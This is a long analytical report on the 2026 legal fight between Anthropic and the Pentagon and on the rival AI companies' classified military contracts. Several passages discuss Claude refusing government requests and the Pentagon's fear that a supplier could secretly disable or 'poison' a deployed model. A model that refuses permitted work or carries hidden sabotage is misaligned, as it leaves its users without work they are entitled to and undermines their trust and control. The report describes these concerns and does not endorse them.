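The Pentagon also had practical worries. Claude is trained to refuse some requests, and in 2025 it refused some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, but in combat there might be no time for that. In his memo, Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed a red line, or could deliver a model with hidden flaws.

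The worry grew when an Anthropic executive reportedly spoke with a Pentagon software vendor and questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but officials could still wonder whether it would object to a later one.

Joel Thayer, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a more moderate version of the argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agrees that the government cannot end a judge's review by invoking "national security", and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the technology will do.

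All this is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so, and its lawsuits challenged the additional penalties.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic asked for only two exceptions. In Amodei's view, the law lags behind AI, so "all lawful uses" would permit surveillance that existing law was never written to address. If the Pentagon really wanted neither use, the exceptions would restrict it very little.

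The Pentagon replied that the problem lay in the precedent and the borderline cases. The two sides seem to have disagreed less about how the military should use Claude than about who should have the final say. Better drafting can settle a disagreement about uses, but it is harder to settle one about who decides that way.

Amodei also presented the limits as technical advice, telling Michael that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise. This argument works well for weapons, since a manufacturer that says a crane cannot safely lift 20 tonnes is not claiming a veto over construction. It works less well for surveillance, where Anthropic's objection was mostly political, although Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

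Anthropic's strongest evidence addressed the fear of sabotage. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot see what users ask it, change it or switch it off. The model does not change by itself, and replacing it means training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its two limits once Claude was on the Pentagon's systems. Press reports had described the limits as built into Claude's safeguards, but Lin found that for Pentagon work they existed only in the contract.

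The government offered no evidence against this account and gradually changed its own. On 17 March Michael declared under oath that Anthropic might well alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that the department worried Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

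But this evidence does not fully answer the worry about refusals. If Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse a kind of request, the refusal stays in the model whether or not the company can access that model. Testing will find many of these refusals, but it cannot cover everything a soldier might ask.

The White House later chose a narrower way to prevent unapproved changes. Its June memorandum on AI in national security bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on without the government's prior approval, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). A contract with that term would have addressed most of Michael's fears about tampering, and Anthropic could have accepted it without giving up either limit.

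### Judge Lin rules for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It needed both to challenge everything, because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The rest of the dispute, including Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the 2010 law, went to Lin's court in California.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends the disputed actions while a case continues. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and it allowed the Pentagon to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April without seeking an emergency stay, and the appeal was paused at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

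In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most points. She found first that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The evidence came largely from the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

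The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe it. The two limits had been in place for two years, and the Pentagon had raised no security concerns in that time. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's friendly email of 4 March suggested to her that the department would still have signed a deal quietly after publicly making an example of the company.

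She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting without giving the company a chance to respond. A hearing might well have made a difference, because the main danger described in Michael's memo, that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, rested on a misunderstanding the company could easily have corrected.

On the 2010 law, Lin focused on the definition of a supply-chain risk: the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. She read this as a law about covert attacks, and thought it did not describe a supplier who openly insists on contract terms. She pointed out that any software vendor could try to hide something in an update, and that Anthropic differed from the others only in its argument with the Pentagon.

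The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and he did not discuss any in his letters to Congress. Under the department's own rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract.

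Hegseth's order to contractors was the easiest part of the case to decide, because the government conceded that no law allowed him to forbid them from doing any business with Anthropic. The government argued that he could not have meant what he wrote, but Lin rejected that argument.

Anthropic lost on some claims. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action. On one procedural claim, she also ruled for agencies that had taken only interim steps.

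### The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon

The case under the 2018 law went before Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. They based the refusal mainly on which side a wrong interim order would hurt more. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict.

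At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao repeatedly brought up how unpredictable AI models are. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". But this is true of every large AI model, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

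On 25 September the D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. The 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk covers "any person" who might sabotage a product, add malicious functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, to disrupt or manipulate how it works or how people use it.

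Much depends on the word "manipulate". A general word at the end of a list often takes its meaning from the words before it, and here those words describe spies and saboteurs. On that reading, the word would not cover Anthropic's conduct. But in ordinary speech a person can manipulate something without ill will, and the majority read the word broadly enough to cover a supplier that openly builds restrictions into its product for reasons it thinks good.

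Katsas relied on three facts: Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the argument over the military operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

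The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that the company had received due process, with prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. The 2018 law requires notice beforehand but lets the secretary delay it in urgent national security cases.

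Henderson dissented. According to Constantin, she thought the law's history showed a concern with hostile states, and that Congress had not been thinking of a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

Henderson has to explain why Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law when the older law says "an adversary". The majority has to explain how far its reading extends, because a lot of ordinary software restricts its users. A mapping program that stops working when its licence expires also limits how the Pentagon can use it, but few people would call its maker a threat to national security.

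Industry groups and legal commentators have focused on this second difficulty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply-chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the decision even though the record of Congress's debates points to a different kind of threat.

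### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different government actions under different laws, so the government can obey both rulings at the same time.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors, the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose a risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
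| What that person might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it was a response to a refused contract term |
| Result | Government may not enforce them | Designation remains in force |

Neither court can overrule the other, and together their rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. The Pentagon cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for unrelated business, and other agencies cannot rely on Trump's February order to drop it.

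The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile than their results. Some of the difference comes from the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which were central to Lin's case and contained the most hostile language. But Lin also struck down a formal designation that Hegseth made on the same day as the one the D.C. Circuit upheld, and Michael's memo was the main justification for both. Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority gave incompatible explanations of why Hegseth acted. She thought the government was punishing a critic, while the majority thought it was dropping a supplier that had refused its terms.

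### The appeal and the government's use of Claude

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and with earlier precedents.

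By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. That is a small sample, and courts of appeals seldom grant requests for full-court review. The designation still applies in the meantime because the judges refused to suspend it in April.

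Constantin reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. The 180-day deadline had passed at the beginning of September.

Other parts of the government became interested in Anthropic again within weeks of the ban. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed officials at several agencies. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April for talks that Anthropic called productive. The press reported at about that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

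Lin noted in late August that the government was still discussing Mythos with Anthropic, which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The talks over the original Pentagon contract were separate, and the exchange of drafts in the court record ends with Michael's email of 4 March.

### What survived, and at what price

Anthropic kept the wording of its limits. It never signed the "all lawful uses" clause, and neither court ordered it to. The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, the only one of Hegseth's two threats that could have forced the company to supply Claude without the limits. But the limits may have been more flexible than Amodei's public statement suggested. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions even to its red lines, provided the Pentagon asked first.

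The working relationship under the contract ended, but the status of the contract itself is less clear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but government lawyers later told Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. For the Pentagon, the difference is now mostly a formality, since the designation bars new work and the department has moved nearly all of its classified use elsewhere.

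The financial cost is uncertain, and the largest figures are Anthropic's own forecasts. The company told Lin that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It estimated the loss to its total 2026 revenue at several billion dollars. Those estimates assumed that all the measures would remain in force, but Lin suspended most of the measures after a month.

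The losses Anthropic could document by then were smaller. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The government pointed to reports that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. No published figure isolates Anthropic's losses under the designation that remains.

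## What did OpenAI, Google, xAI and other suppliers agree to?

While Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms, three rivals were negotiating to do the same work. Between February and April 2026, xAI, OpenAI and Google each agreed to let the military use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI got written limits and kept control of its safeguards. Google reportedly got weaker limits and promised to help change its safeguards when the government asks. xAI has disclosed no limits.

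OpenAI, Google and xAI already held Pentagon contracts, which the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced in *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). Their chatbots were also available on unclassified military systems. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that the companies had lifted their ordinary safeguards on those systems. A source told Axios that "all lawful use" hardly mattered for such work, since people mostly wanted help with their PowerPoint slides. That standard matters much more on classified networks, which the military uses for mission planning and weapons targeting.

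### xAI agrees first

On 19 February, Axios quoted a senior administration official who said that one of the three companies was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level". Another source identified the company as xAI. On 23 February, a defence official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement to put its Grok model on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Neither side has published the exact dates when xAI accepted the standard and signed the agreement.

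The timing helped the Pentagon because Claude had until then been the only model on the classified systems, and officials had no ready replacement. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he could point to a competitor that had already agreed to his terms. An official had acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was also a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three.

No wording from the xAI agreement is public, apart from the "all lawful use" standard that officials described. The contract may still refer to the Pentagon's own policies on weapons, as other suppliers' contracts do. It is also not known who controls Grok's safeguards on classified networks.

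Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, questioned instead whether Grok was safe to use at all, even for undisputed purposes. *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026), from her office, refers to reports that the Pentagon had ignored concerns from several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA). Warren feared that Grok's "apparent lack of adequate guardrails" could endanger troops and the security of classified systems.

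### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

On 23 February, a source told Axios that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal". They reached one on 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it that evening and said it reflected the company's bans on domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*, 2026).

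The next day OpenAI published an explanation and part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the permission that Anthropic had refused two days earlier. It then sets limits on weapons, intelligence work involving Americans' private information, and domestic law enforcement. For law enforcement, it refers to the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police.

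OpenAI kept more control over the technology than Anthropic had. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI operates the safety stack with "full discretion" over it, and engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff. The company claimed that these terms gave its agreement more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's.

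That claim is partly right. On paper, OpenAI had technical means to enforce its limits, while Anthropic's limits for Pentagon work existed only in its contract. But Anthropic's contract prohibited the two uses outright, while OpenAI's limits on them mostly referred to existing laws and policies. OpenAI accepted weaker wording in return for more control over the software. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much misuse the safety stack can catch.

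OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle its dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

### The additions of 2 March

Critics quickly noticed that the surveillance clause covered only "private information" and so left out location records, browsing histories and financial data that an agency could buy from a broker. Altman approached Emil Michael, who had also led the talks with Anthropic, to rework the text. On 2 March OpenAI published two additional sentences, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" and the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of them, including with commercially acquired data.

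The two sides had agreed on this language but had not formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the change. Altman told employees that the company should not have rushed to announce the deal on a Friday and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

A Pentagon official told Axios that the additions proved the quarrel with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The claim has some support, because the Pentagon had now accepted a written limit on purchased data, the gap in the law that Amodei had complained about. That makes it harder to explain the failure of the Anthropic talks as a disagreement over surveillance alone.

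In its March update, OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. OpenAI said serving them would require a new agreement, while Altman said it would require "a follow-on modification" to the existing one. The published contract language contains no such exclusion. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said he did not believe the contract contained one, because it would keep the tools out of urgent intelligence work such as the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not a neutral critic.

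Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, made the more basic complaint that OpenAI was asking people to judge a contract they could not read. "There is nothing OpenAI can do to clarify this except release the contract," he told The Intercept. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but then told a critic on X that she was not obliged to share contract language. She also wrote that she would want to work with the NSA with the right safeguards. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) reported later that month that Warren had written to Altman about the contract, citing legal experts who feared that its exceptions could allow both forbidden uses.

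### Does the contract fix today's law in place?

A limit that refers to the law is only as strong as the law, and the government can change many of its own rules without Congress's approval. OpenAI addressed this in its February post, claiming that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would still have to meet the current standards even if those rules later changed.

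The published text supports that claim for only one document, Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites with the date of its current version, 25 January 2023. The citation is in a sentence that requires rigorous verification, validation and testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment.

The weapons clause bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", without specifying the rules in force on a particular date. Read naturally, this refers to whatever the rules require at the time of use, so if the Pentagon dropped a requirement, the limit would shrink too. "All lawful purposes" would also cover more uses whenever Congress or a court made something lawful.

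The surveillance clause names the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years are part of the laws' names and don't show which version applies. Congress has since amended the 1978 act, and the 2008 amendment allows much of the collection that agencies carry out today. If the year fixed the act's wording, OpenAI's contract would exclude the 2008 powers, and neither side has suggested that it does. The clause also refers to "applicable DoD directives" without naming or dating them.

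On the published text, the dated directive counts against OpenAI, because the drafters knew how to specify a version and did so only there. OpenAI may have a better argument in the parts of the contract it has not published, and a court might also consider what both sides understood when they signed.

The question became practical on 5 June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. If a new version relaxes the testing rules, OpenAI can insist on the 2023 rules, but the published wording gives the company little to rely on if the requirement of human judgment over the use of force is relaxed.

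The additions of 2 March are less exposed to changes in the law because their ban on monitoring Americans with purchased data goes beyond what the law forbids. But the added text opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", and a government lawyer could argue that this phrase limits the ban to what the law already prohibits.

### The third red line and the July principles

OpenAI's third red line, on high-stakes automated decisions, covers harm that doesn't involve weapons or mass surveillance. The company gave the example of a "social credit" system, in which software scores citizens and the state rewards or punishes them based on their scores.

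The contract's limit on high-stakes decisions is much narrower than the slogan. It bars the model from taking over these decisions only if they "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under law, regulation or Pentagon policy. For example, the published text would bar the model from deciding which Pentagon employees lose their security clearances only if one of those rules required an official to approve each decision.

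OpenAI adopted a broader version on 8 July, when it published principles for its work with governments. It now opposes any system that makes or automatically triggers decisions with direct consequences for an identifiable person's rights, liberty, safety, legal status or access to essential services. Its examples include automated findings that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance, arrest or detention. Software that revoked clearances by itself would probably fall under this rule, even if no regulation required a human signature.

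Under the principles, OpenAI also will not support uses that evade the law or oversight, including help with war crimes or with getting around elections. This limit was not among the February red lines. But the principles do not exclude intelligence operations or offensive military operations. OpenAI argues that the line between offensive and defensive operations makes a poor boundary because the same operation can count as either, depending on its purpose.

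OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) states that employees from research, safety, policy and other teams took part in writing it, and that David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped run the process. The company stated that the document's principles cover its existing Pentagon work and that the restrictions in the February agreement are consistent with them.

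That does not make the principles part of the contract, because OpenAI alone wrote them and the Pentagon has not publicly agreed to be bound by them. If the Pentagon wanted a use that the contract permits but the principles reject, OpenAI could object, adjust its safety stack or try to end the partnership, but it could not show that the Pentagon had broken a promise. OpenAI claims the right to narrow, suspend or end a partnership in cases of "sustained or systemic misalignment".

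Many of the principles depend on words such as "appropriate", which OpenAI plans to define case by case. It will review proposed national security and law enforcement work through a set process and document how the principles apply. Earlier decisions will then guide later ones, building up "case law".

This could make the principles firmer. A general rule cannot cover every project in advance, and a written record makes it harder for executives to quietly grant an exception when a customer pressures them. Employees who had seen an earlier refusal could ask why the answer had changed.

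But case law works partly because judges publish their reasons and the losing side can appeal. OpenAI has promised to share its precedents within the company, as far as law and security allow, and to communicate resulting changes to the principles "directly". It has not promised to publish the decisions, and the document does not name who makes them. Outsiders would see the rules change but might never learn which project prompted the change. Precedent can also loosen a rule, since a few approvals of borderline targeting tools could make the next approval routine. OpenAI acknowledges that its commitments may evolve as AI and its safeguards improve.

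### Google's April amendment

Google signed its classified agreement on 27 April, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A company spokesperson confirmed that Google had amended its existing contract and would provide access to its models through an API, which lets the Pentagon's software send requests to them.

The terms of Google's deal with the Pentagon come from a report by The Information, a technology news site, which cited a person familiar with it. Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the terms. The contract is classified, and Google has not published any of it. A separate source confirmed to Axios that the deal allows "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

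According to The Information, Google's contract lets the Pentagon use the company's models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract records a shared understanding that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used" for either without appropriate human oversight and control. Google has no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

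In a contract, "should not" is usually weaker than "shall not", the phrase in OpenAI's March additions. It expresses a shared expectation, so a supplier that sued over a breach would struggle to show that the government had promised anything. The clause on vetoes weakens it further. If the Pentagon lawfully bought location data on millions of Americans and analysed it with Gemini, Google could object that both sides had called this an unintended use, but the Pentagon could answer that the operation was lawful and Google had no say in it.

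Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, made the same criticism publicly. He wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

The veto clause may be less unusual than it sounds, because suppliers seldom have a right to control their customers' operations, and Amodei also accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. The published excerpts of OpenAI's contract contain no such clause, but the full contract might. The duty to adjust filters is the clearer difference between the companies, since OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safeguards.

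Google defended the deal in a statement to Reuters, quoted in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026), which described providing access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" as a responsible approach to national security. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, Google listed logistics, translation, fleet maintenance and cybersecurity among its government work. The contract permits a much wider range of uses than those Google listed.

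According to Fortune (2026), nearly 600 Google employees had by then signed a letter against the deal. They asked the company to refuse all classified work, arguing that this was the only way to guarantee it would avoid the harms they feared. Google signed the deal, although protests over Project Maven in 2018 had led it to give up follow-on work.

Two months earlier, on 11 February, Google told the government that it was leaving a $100 million contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, even though it had advanced in the competition. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Axios reported in February that xAI was bidding in the contest, and that OpenAI had limited its part to turning spoken commands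 into digital instructions, without controlling drones or selecting targets.

Google's choice suggests that it will sell the military a general-purpose model but will not build a weapon's control system. This limits what Google's own engineers build but not what the Pentagon's engineers build with the model. The phrase "any lawful government purpose" seems to cover a drone project like the one Google left.

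### Eight companies on 1 May

Four days after Google signed, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. The U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX was included because it had absorbed xAI. The companies would deploy their AI for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for secret data and its most highly classified systems.

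The Pentagon's first announcement listed seven companies, and Oracle joined a few hours later. OpenAI confirmed that its part was the agreement it had announced in early March, according to SecurityWeek. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026) that some companies were already on contract while others were still finalising the details.

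The list also mixes different kinds of supplier. Oracle mainly provides cloud systems that run other companies' models. Oracle (2026) advertised that the Pentagon would be able to "build, deploy, and scale any model" on them, and its statement included no limits beyond "lawful use". A limit that Google or OpenAI puts on its own model does not bind a company that hosts a different model. The Pentagon also wanted open-source models from this group. Reflection, an Nvidia-backed start-up, had not yet released a model to the public.

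Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that one partner had not wanted to work with the Pentagon in the way the Pentagon wanted. Having several suppliers on the same networks makes it easier to replace a company that insists on its own red lines.

The announcement did not include the contract terms, the payments or when the models would become available. Models can become available long after a contract is signed. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported on 31 August that an OpenAI product went through months of security testing before it was approved, and then only for unclassified work.

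The Washington Post reviewed part of a new agreement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top AI companies agree to work with Pentagon on secret data* (2026). In it, the Pentagon promised to follow the existing policy on human oversight of weapons and the laws that protect Americans against "unlawful or unauthorized domestic surveillance". A person familiar with one company's deal described similar language to the Associated Press, including human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Neither report named the company, and both may concern the same contract.

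Promises of this kind add very little to the Pentagon's obligations, because it must obey the law and its own policies with or without a contract. But they might let a supplier claim a breach if the Pentagon ignored its directive, when the supplier would otherwise have no standing to object. If the Pentagon rewrote the directive, following the new version would probably satisfy the promise, unless the contract specifies the old one.

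Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth on 6 July for the full terms of all eight agreements, including changes proposed during negotiations (Warren, 2026). She asked whether the terms were identical, whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic had not, and how xAI's February contract differed from the May agreements. She also asked whether the contracts allow "incidental" surveillance, in which an agency collects other people's data while pursuing a target. She urged the seven companies other than OpenAI to release their contracts in full (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

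She asked Hegseth to reply by 20 July, and no public reply is known. He may have answered privately, since her letter asked for responses to be unclassified "to the maximum extent practicable", which left room for classified ones.

### The contract records released in September

A lawsuit produced more than the senator's letter did. The Intercept, a news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many of which the government had heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with later amendments.

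Under the original contracts, the four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Possible uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", and all four contracts provided for the company and the government to exchange information. Anthropic also signed these terms, so its later refusal was not a refusal to help the military fight.

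The release includes only one document on classified work, OpenAI's amendment dated 27 February. One clause lets the company's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region of the world. This confirms OpenAI's statement that its staff would work alongside the government, but engineers who help the military use a system do not necessarily police that use. The section titled "System Oversight" might explain their role, but the government blacked out all of it. The released xAI and Google papers have no such section, but this is little evidence of what those companies finally signed, because their classified agreements were still to come in September.

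The release also started an argument about the phrase "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that one document, an updated contract labelled "P00003", required OpenAI to deliver models for national security with such rates. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003 that day. If that version included the phrase, OpenAI promised a model that seldom refuses, and three weeks later told the public that it was unwilling to remove key safeguards.

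OpenAI's spokesperson said that the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final text. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date. The Pentagon said that the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether an earlier one contained it.

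The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was labelled a draft. That supports its original reading, but a clerical mistake is also plausible. OpenAI's explanation is specific enough that the correct document could disprove it. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as its articles disclose. By both accounts, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading as the disputed clause, but the government redacted its text.

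The best evidence for each company's terms therefore ranges from published contract language to nothing beyond a press release.

| Company and date | Grant of use | Stated limits | Control of safeguards | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, now part of SpaceX; signed by 23 February 2026 | "All lawful use" | None public | Not public | Officials and unnamed sources quoted by Axios; no contract text |
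| OpenAI; 27 February 2026, additions published 2 March | "All lawful purposes" | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where rules require human control; no intentional domestic surveillance of US persons; no takeover of decisions that need human approval | OpenAI, with "full discretion" | Contract excerpts from OpenAI; heavily redacted amendment obtained by Biddle |
| Google; 27 April 2026 | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not be used" for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance at home unless humans keep appropriate oversight | Google, but it must help adjust filters at the government's request | One press report of a classified contract, relayed by The Jerusalem Post; Google confirms the amendment |
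| Oracle; 1 May 2026 | "Lawful use" | None public | Not public | Press release from Oracle |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection; announced 1 May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | None public for any named company; reporters saw promises to follow existing law and policy in at least one unnamed company's agreement | Not public | Announcement from the U.S. Department of War; partial text described by The Philadelphia Inquirer |

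## What do the limits on autonomous weapons forbid, and what do they allow?

In April 2026, Axios observed that Google and OpenAI both claim the same red line against AI for autonomous weapons. But their written terms differ from each other and from Anthropic's. Some forbid a kind of weapon, while others forbid little that the Pentagon's own policy allows.

Three of the four main texts are contract terms with the Pentagon, and the fourth is the principles OpenAI published in July. xAI has not disclosed any wording.

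| Text | Operative words | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms for Pentagon users, before the 2026 dispute | No "lethal autonomous warfare"; Amodei describes the excluded weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" | Ban |
| OpenAI's contract, February 2026 | No use to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Ban that applies only on a condition |
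| OpenAI's principles, July 2026 | No systems that engage targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters" | Company rule that the Pentagon has not signed |
| Google's contract, April 2026, as reported | "Not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Statement of shared intent |

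### What each wording does

Anthropic's limit bans the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, even where the law permits them. Under those terms, the Pentagon would have broken the contract by running Claude in such a weapon, even if every required official had approved the weapon.

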